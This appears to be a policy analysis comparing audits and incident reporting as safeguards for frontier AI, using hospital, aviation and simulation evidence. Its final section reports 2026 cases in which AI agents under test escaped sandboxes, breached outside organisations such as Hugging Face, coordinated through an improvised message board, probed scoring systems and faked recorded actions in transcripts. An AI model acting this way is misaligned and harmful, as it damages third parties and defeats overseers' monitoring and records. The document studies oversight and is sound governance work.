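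Even with known defects to look for, there would be too few trials to establish how often a mechanism fails. To be 95% confident that it fails less than one time in ten, you need about 30 trials with no failures. For less than one time in a hundred, you need about 300. Six companies signed the White House accord. With one audit of each company a year, 30 trials would take five years, and by then the companies, their models and probably the auditors' methods would have changed. Unlike a valve, a developer can also learn what auditors look for and arrange its records accordingly.

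A claim that several institutions together meet a demanding safety target usually rests on judgement. The engineering rule that safeguards should be independent is still useful without numbers, because an official can take any two safeguards and ask whether a single event, company or mistake would defeat both.

### Combinations that help and combinations that hinder

Failure rates also leave out how mechanisms change each other's effects. Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and Darren Sinclair examined this for environmental policy in their 1998 book *Smart Regulation*. *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017) restates their account, which sorts combinations into those where the mechanisms always help each other, those where they hinder each other, and those whose effect depends on the context.

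Gunningham and Sinclair use voluntary programmes and binding performance standards as their example of a helpful combination. Under the American 33/50 programme, the Environmental Protection Agency encouraged companies to reduce releases of toxic chemicals voluntarily, while the existing rules stayed in force. The rules kept companies outside the programme from polluting freely, and the programme brought reductions that the rules didn't require. They add that the programme had to aim higher than the rules, because combining two measures with the same target would have been duplicative at best.

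A carbon tax and a rule requiring particular energy-saving technology can hinder each other. The tax is meant to let companies that can cut emissions cheaply do most of the cutting. If every company must cut emissions in the way the rule specifies, companies can't choose how to respond to the tax, and it does little except raise revenue.

In Illinois, developers write the safety frameworks that auditors will check them against, which may give a developer that expects a strict audit a reason to promise less. The audit would then improve compliance with the framework but weaken the framework. In terms of v, the audit and the framework could be worth less together than the framework alone. This is only a prediction, since no audits have taken place yet. Legislators could reduce the risk by setting minimum standards.

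Gunningham and Sinclair also recommend holding some instruments in reserve. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to regulate itself. INPO relied on education, peer pressure and increasingly severe letters, which failed with some plants. After five years of frustration, it turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. Gunningham and Sinclair call the government regulator a "gorilla in the closet" and think it secured INPO's success. INPO depended on government regulation, though from outside it might have looked like a replacement for it. No comparable regulator stands behind the White House accord to act against companies that ignore their peers.

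But a reserve power takes time to use. Gunningham and Sinclair say that gradual escalation is inappropriate where there is a serious risk of imminent, irreversible loss or catastrophic damage. The frontier AI laws are meant to prevent harms of this kind. INPO could spend five years on a badly run plant because the plant happened not to melt down in that time. A backup against a catastrophic AI failure has to be working before the first safeguard fails.

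They warn against "smorgasbordism", their word for using every complementary instrument when fewer would do. They also acknowledge the criticism that the theory neglects institutional limits, and they complain that governments have adopted the phrase "smart regulation" while picking the tools that suit them politically. They classify combinations using reasoning and selected examples, so their classification suggests which interactions to look for in AI governance but doesn't show how large they would be.

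### Ratings and simulations of AI safeguards

Several recent papers try to compare combinations of AI safeguards directly. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use against an earlier list of controls on computer hardware and data centres, and counted twelve as substitutes for a hardware-level mechanism. In nine cases, the two mechanisms do roughly the same thing at different stages. For example, a cloud provider can check a customer's identity before renting out computers to train a model, or when the customer sends requests to a finished model.

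Ansari calls the other three layered substitutes. One of them restricts a model to certain countries, but it relies on hardware that can prove where the chips are. The two mechanisms are complements by the definitions used here, because the restriction does little without proof of location. Anyone who relied on the count of twelve and dropped the hardware control would also disable the restriction.

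Ansari attaches two conditions to the other nine. Most of the regulated activity must happen at the stage where the mechanism applies, and developers must have only limited ability to move computing work between training and use. Ansari argues that the second condition is weakening, since developers can now improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power when it responds. A rule covering only one stage would miss work moved to the other, so two mechanisms that could once replace each other would both be necessary.

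The ratings also include a clear case of common-cause failure. Ansari finds ten of the twenty mechanisms inadequate against a government that runs models on its own computers, because each depends on a commercial platform that the government doesn't use. Usage records, identity checks, content filters and an emergency shutdown may look like four separate layers of protection, but they all fail when the user leaves the platform. These are one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were for use, but not which mechanisms could replace which.

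Ghanem and Al-Bander attach numbers to their grades. They consider an AI agent that checks invoices, and calculate how often an audit would catch and report a fault that the agent had missed:

| Audit arrangement | Faults caught and reported, for the type of fault it handles worst |
|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 8.9% |
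| Internal team, different models plus fixed checks, independently verifiable records | 51.6% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander say clearly that they chose the inputs behind these results, which seem to show that changing the checking model matters much more than bringing in outsiders. They assumed that 90% of the misses by a checker from the same model family have a common cause, compared with 5% for the most diverse arrangement, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. If the internal team reported only 10%, its result would drop to about 8.6% and its advantage over the outside firm would disappear. The zero in the first row also follows from their assumption that ordinary logs can't reveal certain faults.

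Ghanem and Al-Bander's only calibration against measured AI performance uses nine AI judges from seven model families, which earlier researchers found to be worth roughly two independent votes. In the beta-factor model, this implies a beta of up to 0.46. They report that IEC 61508 expects roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse electronic systems. However, the judges were scoring AI-generated text and may behave differently as auditors. The figures also don't show why the judges agreed. If nine reviewers each miss 10% of faults because they share fixed blind spots, they would all miss the same fault about 4.6% of the time. If they miss them because some faults are harder to find than others, the figure could be as low as 0.9%. An official deciding whether to pay for more reviewers would need to know which explanation is right, and data on pairs of reviewers can't show this.

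Simulations can show how companies might adapt to a safeguard, which a fixed failure rate can't. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. They varied only whether the evaluator published its test questions and scoring weights or kept them private. Keeping them private, a precaution against gaming, narrowed the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. But Dave and colleagues built in a mismatch between what the tests reward and what customers need, and a rule that spending on safety makes incidents less likely. They call the simulation a hypothesis generator and suggest that others use it to study policy choices, but they did not compare audits with incident reports themselves.

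*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) comes closer to testing a combination. It compares five simulated regulatory regimes, one of which adds randomised audits and a delayed, imperfect signal of actual harm, somewhat like incident reports. On average, the regulator in this regime carries out no more audits than its budget already allowed, which helps to separate the effect of better-aimed audits from that of more audits. However, the design assigns each type of company behaviour a cost and an amount of hidden harm in advance. For instance, going beyond the rules causes half as much hidden harm as ordinary compliance. Any regime that pushes companies to exceed the rules will therefore look safer, whether or not real companies that do so cause less harm.

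The 2025 paper *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* proposes a simulation laboratory that would search for policies that strengthen or undermine each other, using simulated companies matched to real data. Much of that data doesn't exist yet for audits and incident reports. Ghanem and Al-Bander plan to collect some for AI auditors by planting known faults and counting how many each type of audit catches. A state could similarly hide a few known errors in the records that auditors and reporting staff examine, then compare which errors each group finds.

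## Whether incident reports can replace audits as a source of warning

A state that receives incident reports could do without audits if the reports gave it the same warnings. The argument for relying on reports alone has four premises:

1. A dangerous condition causes visible events before it causes a catastrophe.
2. The people who see these events recognise them and report them.
3. The reports reveal the condition that caused the events.
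4. The reports arrive while there is still time to correct it.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true of the same danger. It does have some force, since reports draw on real use and cost much less than audits.

### Whether warnings come before a catastrophe

A hospital with slippery floors will probably have many minor falls before one kills a patient. A developer with weak security may get no such warning, because a thief who can copy its model weights has no reason to attempt a smaller theft first.

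Suppose a dangerous condition causes warnings and catastrophes at random, each at a steady rate, with an average of r warnings for every catastrophe. The chance that at least one warning comes before the first catastrophe is r/(r + 1), which is 99% if r is 100 but only 50% if r is 1.

For a reporting duty, r should include only the warnings that the law requires someone to report. California and Illinois exclude most near misses. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. They add that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. A condition that produces a hundred near misses for every catastrophe may therefore produce only one or two reportable events.

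### How much harm hospital staff report

The second premise has been tested best in hospitals, because researchers can search patients' records for harm and then check whether staff reported it. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this nationally for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), starting with a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and physicians examined the suspicious cases. They identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

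HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether each event was in their incident reporting systems. All 189 hospitals that answered had such a system. Staff had reported 40 of the 293 events for which hospitals gave answers, or 14%, and only two of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death. The hospitals answered about two years after the events and may have overlooked some reports, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

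Fear of blame may explain some of the missing reports, but hospital administrators told HHS OIG that for 62% of all the events, staff probably hadn't thought there was anything to report. Often nobody had made an obvious error, or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that type. If staff had reported all of these, the reporting rate would have risen from 14% to only 38%.

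Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of the 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment and everyone agrees that it is an incident, while an infection develops over days and may look like part of the illness. Reporting therefore depends on which problems staff can recognize as incidents, as well as on their diligence. At an AI developer, an intruder in the network would resemble a fall, while a safety test that becomes a little less thorough with each release would be more like an infection, because engineers might never see a single event that seemed worth reporting.

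HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018, and its *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) again found large gaps. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered for 266 events, of which 49% were missing from their systems and another 16% were unclear. Hospitals had definitely recorded only the remaining 35% or so. This is much higher than the earlier 14%, but it also counts events recorded by other surveillance systems, so staff may not be reporting any more than before. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that several hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death, which is close to the threshold in the American AI laws.

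Even when a hospital has recorded an event, the authorities may not hear of it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that 15 of the 94 recorded events met federal or state reporting requirements, and hospitals had reported five of those 15. An earlier HHS OIG study, described in *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, estimated that 12% of harm events met state reporting requirements but that hospitals reported only 1%. In most of the missing cases, the hospital's own reporting system hadn't identified the event, and a legal duty to report can't give a state information that the company doesn't have.

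These rates can go into the model of warnings. If staff report a fraction p of warnings, the chance that someone reports at least one before the catastrophe is pr/(pr + 1):

| Warnings per catastrophe | Staff report all warnings | Staff report 35% | Staff report 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | 78% | 58% |
| 1 | 50% | 26% | 12% |

Reports work best in the top row, where warnings are so plentiful that the state will probably hear of one even if most go unreported. But the formula assumes that every warning has the same chance of being reported, and the hospital evidence suggests otherwise. If staff consider a whole type of event normal, p is close to zero for that type, and even a hundred such warnings may produce no report.

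### Whether reports reveal the cause in time

Incident reports are better than audits at explaining what happened. The administrators HHS OIG interviewed valued them because staff who had been present could describe the circumstances and the breakdowns that contributed to the event. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* notes that someone reading the records later often cannot question the people involved.

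Still, 16 of the 34 administrators said that reports often needed further investigation to be meaningful. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after five. Sidhu and colleagues cite Wei and Heim for the view that good incident governance reduces harm, but stress that collecting information doesn't reduce risk by itself.

An AI incident may be harder to explain than a hospital incident, since the person reporting it may know only what the model did. To find out why the model did it, an investigator would need records of users' requests, the model's actions in response, and any recent changes to its permissions or safeguards. In the European Commission's draft template, the initial report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report covers the root cause. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions may produce uninformative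 answers unless a formal investigation follows, which would involve some of the same work as an audit.

The state laws require incident reports within days, so reports usually arrive sooner than a yearly audit. But the deadline doesn't help until somebody notices the incident, and the first person to notice may work outside the company that must report it. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the signs of an AI incident may be divided among the developer, cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications that use the model. A fraud victim's bank, for example, might see the loss without knowing that a model was involved.

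Incident reports also come too late to prevent the first harm, however short the reporting deadline, whereas an audit or external evaluation before release could prevent it. A careless surgeon harms patients one at a time, so an early report may protect later patients. But a developer may give the same flawed model to all its customers on the same day, so many of them could be harmed before a report can help.

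### Whether audits can replace reports

The opposite proposal, to audit thoroughly and stop collecting incident reports, works only if auditors know what to look for, their findings remain valid until the next audit, and the conditions they examine resemble real use.

Supporters of audits can point to *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011), which compared three ways of detecting harm in the same 795 patient records from three American hospitals with strong safety programmes. In the first, trained reviewers searched each record for triggers, clues such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, and a physician confirmed any harm. The second used automated indicators that scan the diagnosis codes entered when a patient leaves. The third relied on the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems.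 Together the methods found 393 harmful events, of which Classen and colleagues credit 354 to record review, 35 to the automated indicators and four to staff reports.

Those three numbers add up to exactly 393, so if they are each method's full count, no two methods found the same event. That is unlikely, because record review appears to find about nine in ten events and should have found most of the four that staff reported. If the methods were independent, the chance of it missing all four would be about one in 10,000. Classen and colleagues more likely credited each event to only one method, in which case staff may have reported more than four events.

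A separate check at one of the hospitals gives firmer support. A local team examined everything known about the same patients, including their other health records. Of the patients this team found had been harmed, record review had identified 94.9%, the automated indicators 5.8%, and voluntary reports none. The institute that developed the record-review tool partly funded the study, and all of the study's authors had some affiliation with it. HHS OIG's nurses also used a modified version of the tool, so the two studies aren't fully independent, and both could have missed any type of harm that the tool's triggers don't cover.

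Hospital record reviews are weak evidence for AI audits, because record reviewers search a sample of real cases for harm, while an Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a developer has complied with the law and its own framework. The closest hospital equivalent is accreditation, in which a private body inspects a hospital against set standards. In HHS OIG's 2012 study, 98% of the hospitals had qualified through accreditation as meeting Medicare's conditions, which included tracking errors and harm to patients.

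Yet staff at these hospitals had not reported 86% of the harm. The accreditors told HHS OIG that they looked at how hospitals used information about events, not how they collected it, and wouldn't examine a reporting system unless they saw signs of a problem. An AI auditor could similarly confirm that a developer discusses every incident report at a monthly meeting without asking how many incidents go unreported.

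Record review works well partly because medicine has a long list of clues that a patient was harmed. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier AI. Sidhu and colleagues note that tests before release cover failures that somebody anticipated, while real use can bring new behaviour, deliberate attacks and uses that nobody planned for. An auditor working from a list of last year's failures might catch those that recur but miss many of the new ones.

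Some audit findings stay accurate longer than others. If an auditor finds that the safety team has the authority to block a release, that will probably still be true when the company trains its next model. But a finding about a model's behaviour can become out of date as soon as the developer changes the model or gives it new tools. If a developer releases a new model every three months and a yearly audit examines only the current one, the auditor will never examine three out of every four models.

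The audit also takes time. HHS OIG's 2025 report described patients who had left hospital in 2018. That was a national study, and a single hospital can audit its own records much faster. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a team at a Swedish university hospital that reviewed 20 randomly chosen records every month for four years.

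Hospital reviewers read the records of real patients, so they have little need to worry about whether their material resembles real use. External evaluators of AI usually create their own tests, and a model that detects a test may behave differently from usual. An auditor could avoid this problem by reading a random sample of real conversations, but these contain people's medical questions and business secrets. Removing names may not be enough to protect users. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover their identities.

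### What each method finds that the others miss

Even if record review finds far more harm than staff reports do, reports could still be worth keeping if they reveal events that record review misses. In one smaller study, researchers at a British district general hospital followed 288 patients using three methods. Record review found 26 events that harmed patients and 40 that could have. Staff reported 11 events that could have caused harm but none that did, and pharmacists checking prescriptions found 10 medication errors, none of which caused harm. The three methods mostly found different kinds of events.

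*Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) compared five sources in Dutch general practice: doctors' reports, pharmacists' reports, a survey of patients, a random sample of records, and a review of all patients who had died. Together they identified 68 events, and no event came from more than one source. The patient survey found the most. However, only five doctors took part, and the lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that the methods detect different kinds of events. If there are hundreds of events and each method finds a dozen, the methods will rarely find the same one even if they are looking for the same things.

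A larger hospital comparison, of 1,006 admissions, allows an estimate of how many incidents both methods missed. Reviewers of case notes found 303 safety incidents and staff reported 54, for a total of 324 different incidents, so 33 were found by both methods (303 + 54 − 324). The reviewers therefore found 61% of the incidents that staff reported. If they found the same share of all incidents, there were about 496 altogether, and both methods missed about 170.

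This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent. The number of incidents that both missed is higher if they tend to catch the same obvious ones, and lower if they tend to catch different kinds. Either way, the reports added 21 incidents to the 303 that the reviewers found, an increase of 7%.

The Swedish figures suggest a better reason to keep reports, which is that most of them concern something other than the harm found by record review. Rutberg and colleagues found 271 harmful events in 960 records, of which staff had reported 17, or 6.3%. But staff were willing to report, and over the same four years they filed 24,834 reports of harm, incidents and near misses, or about 19 for every 100 admissions. Record review found about 28 harmful events per 100 admissions. If staff reported 6.3% of those, those events would account for fewer than two of the 19 reports. Most of the others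 presumably concerned near misses and risks, or harm that record review doesn't detect.

Rutberg and colleagues therefore see identifying risks and near misses as the strength of reporting systems, and they recommend using several methods together. Hogan, Olsen and Scobie (2008) reach a similar conclusion in *What can we learn about patient safety from information sources* after comparing seven information sources within a hospital. In the second premise's terms, staff reports count harm poorly but may be a good source of the warnings that precede it.

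### How aviation combines three sources

Aviation safety information in the United States comes from three sources that could look like duplicates. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and reporting gives them some protection from penalties. Many airlines also analyse the data their aircraft record on routine flights, which is called flight-data monitoring. FAA inspectors visit airlines, check training and maintenance records, and observe crews at work.

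Suppose aircraft often descend too steeply towards a particular airport. Flight-data monitoring would show how often this happens, including on flights where the crew noticed nothing unusual, but the recorded speeds and altitudes wouldn't show why. A pilot might explain the cause in a report, perhaps that controllers keep aircraft high until the last few minutes because of other traffic. An inspector on one of these flights would see only one steep descent and might not think it important.

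The inspector has the advantage in other cases. If a mechanic signed for a check that nobody carried out, the aircraft might fly normally for months. The flight data would look fine, the pilots would have nothing to report, and the mechanic would be unlikely to admit it. An inspector who compared the signature with the work schedule could discover the missed check before anything broke.

The three sources partly overlap in what they detect, but they also complement each other. Analysts who read several reports about one airport can search the flight data to see whether the problem is common, and they can use an unexplained pattern in the data to choose which reports to read. "Detecting unsafe flying" is therefore too broad a description of the sources' function for deciding whether one of them could be dropped. This doesn't show that each is worth its cost, since aviation is safe for many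 reasons and keeping three programmes may be partly habit.

Frontier AI has rough counterparts to all three. Developers run automated monitors over their models' inputs and outputs, as airlines do with flight data. Staff and users can report what they see, and auditors can inspect the company. People seem to notice things that the monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. The share could be quite different for the dangerous behaviour that frontier AI laws address.

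### What carries over to frontier AI

The hospital finding most likely to apply to AI is that people don't report what they regard as normal. According to Becker's Hospital Review, staff in HHS OIG's second study hadn't considered 46% of the missed events to be harm and described them as known complications or side effects. Engineers who often see a model work around a restriction during testing may come to regard the behavior as a known quirk. Nothing about AI makes this less likely, and the lack of an agreed definition probably makes it worse.

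Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include harm that could have happened but didn't. It is also unclear how to count incidents, since a developer could file one report or ten thousand for a single flaw that affects ten thousand users. The researchers also found no consensus on what reports are for. A regulator needs detailed accounts to explain individual failures, but needs the same few facts about every incident to identify trends, so a form designed for one purpose may be nearly useless for the other.

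The hospital studies also relied on a measure of activity, which AI regulators don't have. Rutberg and colleagues could divide reports by admissions, and an airline knows how many flights it operated. A state office that receives ten reports from one developer and two from another can't tell which is safer unless it knows how much people use each company's models and for what. Even then, the developer with ten reports might be better at noticing incidents. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators told HHS OIG that they had trouble interpreting their data, for example because a rise in reports could mean either more harm or better reporting.

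Hospitals solve this problem by having reviewers read a few hundred randomly chosen records and estimate the rate of harm from them. This works because harm is common; about a fifth of the patients in the Swedish sample had been harmed. Catastrophic behaviour in an AI model should be far rarer. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, an auditor would have to examine about three million randomly chosen uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Swedish hospital set a limit of 20 minutes for the first reading of a record. At 20 minutes per use, the audit would take about a million hours.

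Automated monitors could do most of that reading, but only for behaviour that somebody has taught them to recognise. Users, however, are present every time. If people used the same model 100 million times, the dangerous behaviour would occur about 100 times. If users could see the behaviour and reported it only 1% of the time, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one report.

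## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

Several times in 2026, AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps on their own) broke into outside organisations' computer systems or tried to. Developers and victims have since published some of the dates on which people noticed, so these cases can show which mechanisms gave the first warning, who received it and how long it took. A dash in the table marks a gap in the timeline.

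| Case | Date of event | Who noticed first, and how | When the victim learned | When a government learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, from monitoring its own systems | By 13 July; who was responsible, 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | The attack, 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic, from a search of its test records in July | — | — | 30 July |
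| Agents in UK AI Security Institute tests target outsiders | 25–28 July | The institute, from unusual data transfers | — | 28 July (the institute is a government body) | 4 August |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September (the government is the victim) | 10 September | — |
| Google test breaches | May | — | — | — | September |
| Meta models hack real systems in testing | — | — | — | — | August |

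### Detection by the victim

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. During the testing, agents left the test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security signals. The company cut off the attackers on 13 July, two days after the first compromise. On 16 July it published the disclosure, which said it had told law enforcement. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, found it unclear whether and when the FBI had heard about the incident, and the FBI declined to comment.

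Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose system it was. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The staff who investigated found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, although the activity itself wasn't part of the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked about the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and that an OpenAI address had appeared in its investigation. The companies then realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, which The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of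 Hugging Face systems, companies say* puts at five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

The two companies' records were complements in the sense defined earlier. Hugging Face's records showed what the attacker had done, and OpenAI's showed who the attacker was. Either company might have worked out the rest alone, since Hugging Face had the address and OpenAI had the credentials, but doing so would probably have taken longer.

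### Alerts and records inside the companies

OpenAI had received warnings well before the attack. Its technical report describes three:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
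- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and told its maker about the flaw.

OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July problem didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered.

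The warnings came early enough, but people didn't recognise what they meant. Hospital staff failed to report most harm for much the same reason. A legal duty to report would probably not have helped, because people who saw no need to stop a test on 27 June were unlikely to think the same event worth reporting to a state. An auditor might have spotted the weakness, but only by visiting at the right time and asking how alerts reached the people responsible for safety.

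OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate after learning what to look for. Its staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, and the test had continued. OpenAI has made another change that deals with this more directly, and now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

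The investigation also found that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project had used Hugging Face accounts whose credentials were exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. But OpenAI might never have looked closely enough to find it if the attack hadn't happened.

Anthropic made its discovery by searching old records, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that OpenAI's announcement prompted the search. On 30 July, nine days after the announcement, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran the tests with an outside partner, Irregular, and that a misunderstanding between them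 had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic had therefore held the evidence for about three months before anyone looked for it. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), the review looked specifically for signs that models had reached the internet during tests. The evidence was also sparse. Willison quotes Anthropic's count of 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking at least one of the six. The auditor would have had to read more than 15,000 to have an even chance.

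This is the clearest case of one developer's warning helping another, which was the purpose suggested earlier for California's reporting deadline. But the warning was a public announcement. A confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services would have reached Anthropic only if somebody had passed it on, and the office's anonymous yearly summary would have come much too late. A prompt public notice can therefore warn other developers more effectively than a confidential report, even one filed on time.

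Meta's incidents may have come to light in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that Meta, like Anthropic, disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement had some influence, but it doesn't show how Meta found out about the hacking.

### Deliberate testing

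The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in July, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents then took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, dates the activity to 25–28 July and says the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no harm.

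The institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Cyber Daily reports that the institute began investigating within an hour and published its findings on 4 August. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

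Someone who read a random 30 of the 122 runs would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Anthropic's rate was much lower, at six runs in 141,006, but Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a large collection of tests, whereas AISI counted failed attempts and had deliberately given its agents the internet. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the models behaved much worse for AISI. It does show that an auditor needs some idea of how common a problem is to choose a sensible sample size.

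The test gave AISI information it hadn't planned to collect. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviour, of a severity the institute had not anticipated. But the test also created the danger, as tests had at OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator who gives a capable model tools and removes its safeguards also needs someone to watch the evaluation, and at AISI network monitoring raised the alarm.

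### Questions from the press

Journalists uncovered part of the Hugging Face story. Forlini reports that Reuters first revealed on 28 July that the agents had also used systems at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. OpenAI confirmed that day that its models had broken into four accounts on four services, but didn't name the services. The first reports suggested that the agents had hacked Modal itself. On 29 July, Hugging Face clarified that the agents had entered through an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers.

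Google's case may belong here too. In September the company confirmed that breaches happened during a test in May, so the public waited at least three months to find out. Companies usually confirm something because somebody has asked about it, but we can't tell from that whether Google already knew about the breaches.

The Australian government learned on 10 September of the 18 June access to its Medicare portal. That 84-day delay is the longest in the table among incidents where both dates are known. It could mean that nobody noticed the access for most of that time, or that somebody noticed early and said nothing. A better monitor would help in the first case, and a reporting duty or a whistleblower would help in the second.

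Neither an audit nor a compulsory incident report produced the first warning in any case where the discoverer is known. This is weak evidence against either mechanism, because Illinois audits don't begin until 2028 and these cases don't show what an audit would have found. There are only six cases, all of which somebody discovered and disclosed. If a victim didn't notice a break-in and the developer never searched its records, the incident isn't in the table. The typical delay across all incidents is therefore probably longer than these dates suggest.

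### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both published accounts of the July attack. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report and 44 days after the attack ended. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

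METR found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Forlini had noted in July that OpenAI's wording left open whether models it hadn't named were also involved. METR attributed about 95% of the agents involved to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, though it couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models.

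OpenAI's technical report says that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. A developer that accepted OpenAI's simpler explanation might hide the answers better without making the agents any less inclined to study the scorer.

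The accounts also seem to conflict on whether agents altered the records. METR found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), agents had faked some recorded actions, so the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means different records from those METR read. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the scorer, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. Auditors would normally rely on transcripts like these, so it would be useful to know which records the agents could change.

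METR's persistence about missing data was perhaps its most useful contribution for anyone designing an audit. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these left out most of the agents involved. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to find the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

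The investigation had serious limits as a check on OpenAI. The seven agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards, response or planned remedies. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't verify it. What the public knows about OpenAI's missed alert of 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. It stands by those conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. A reader commenting on the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that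 American transport accident investigators have.

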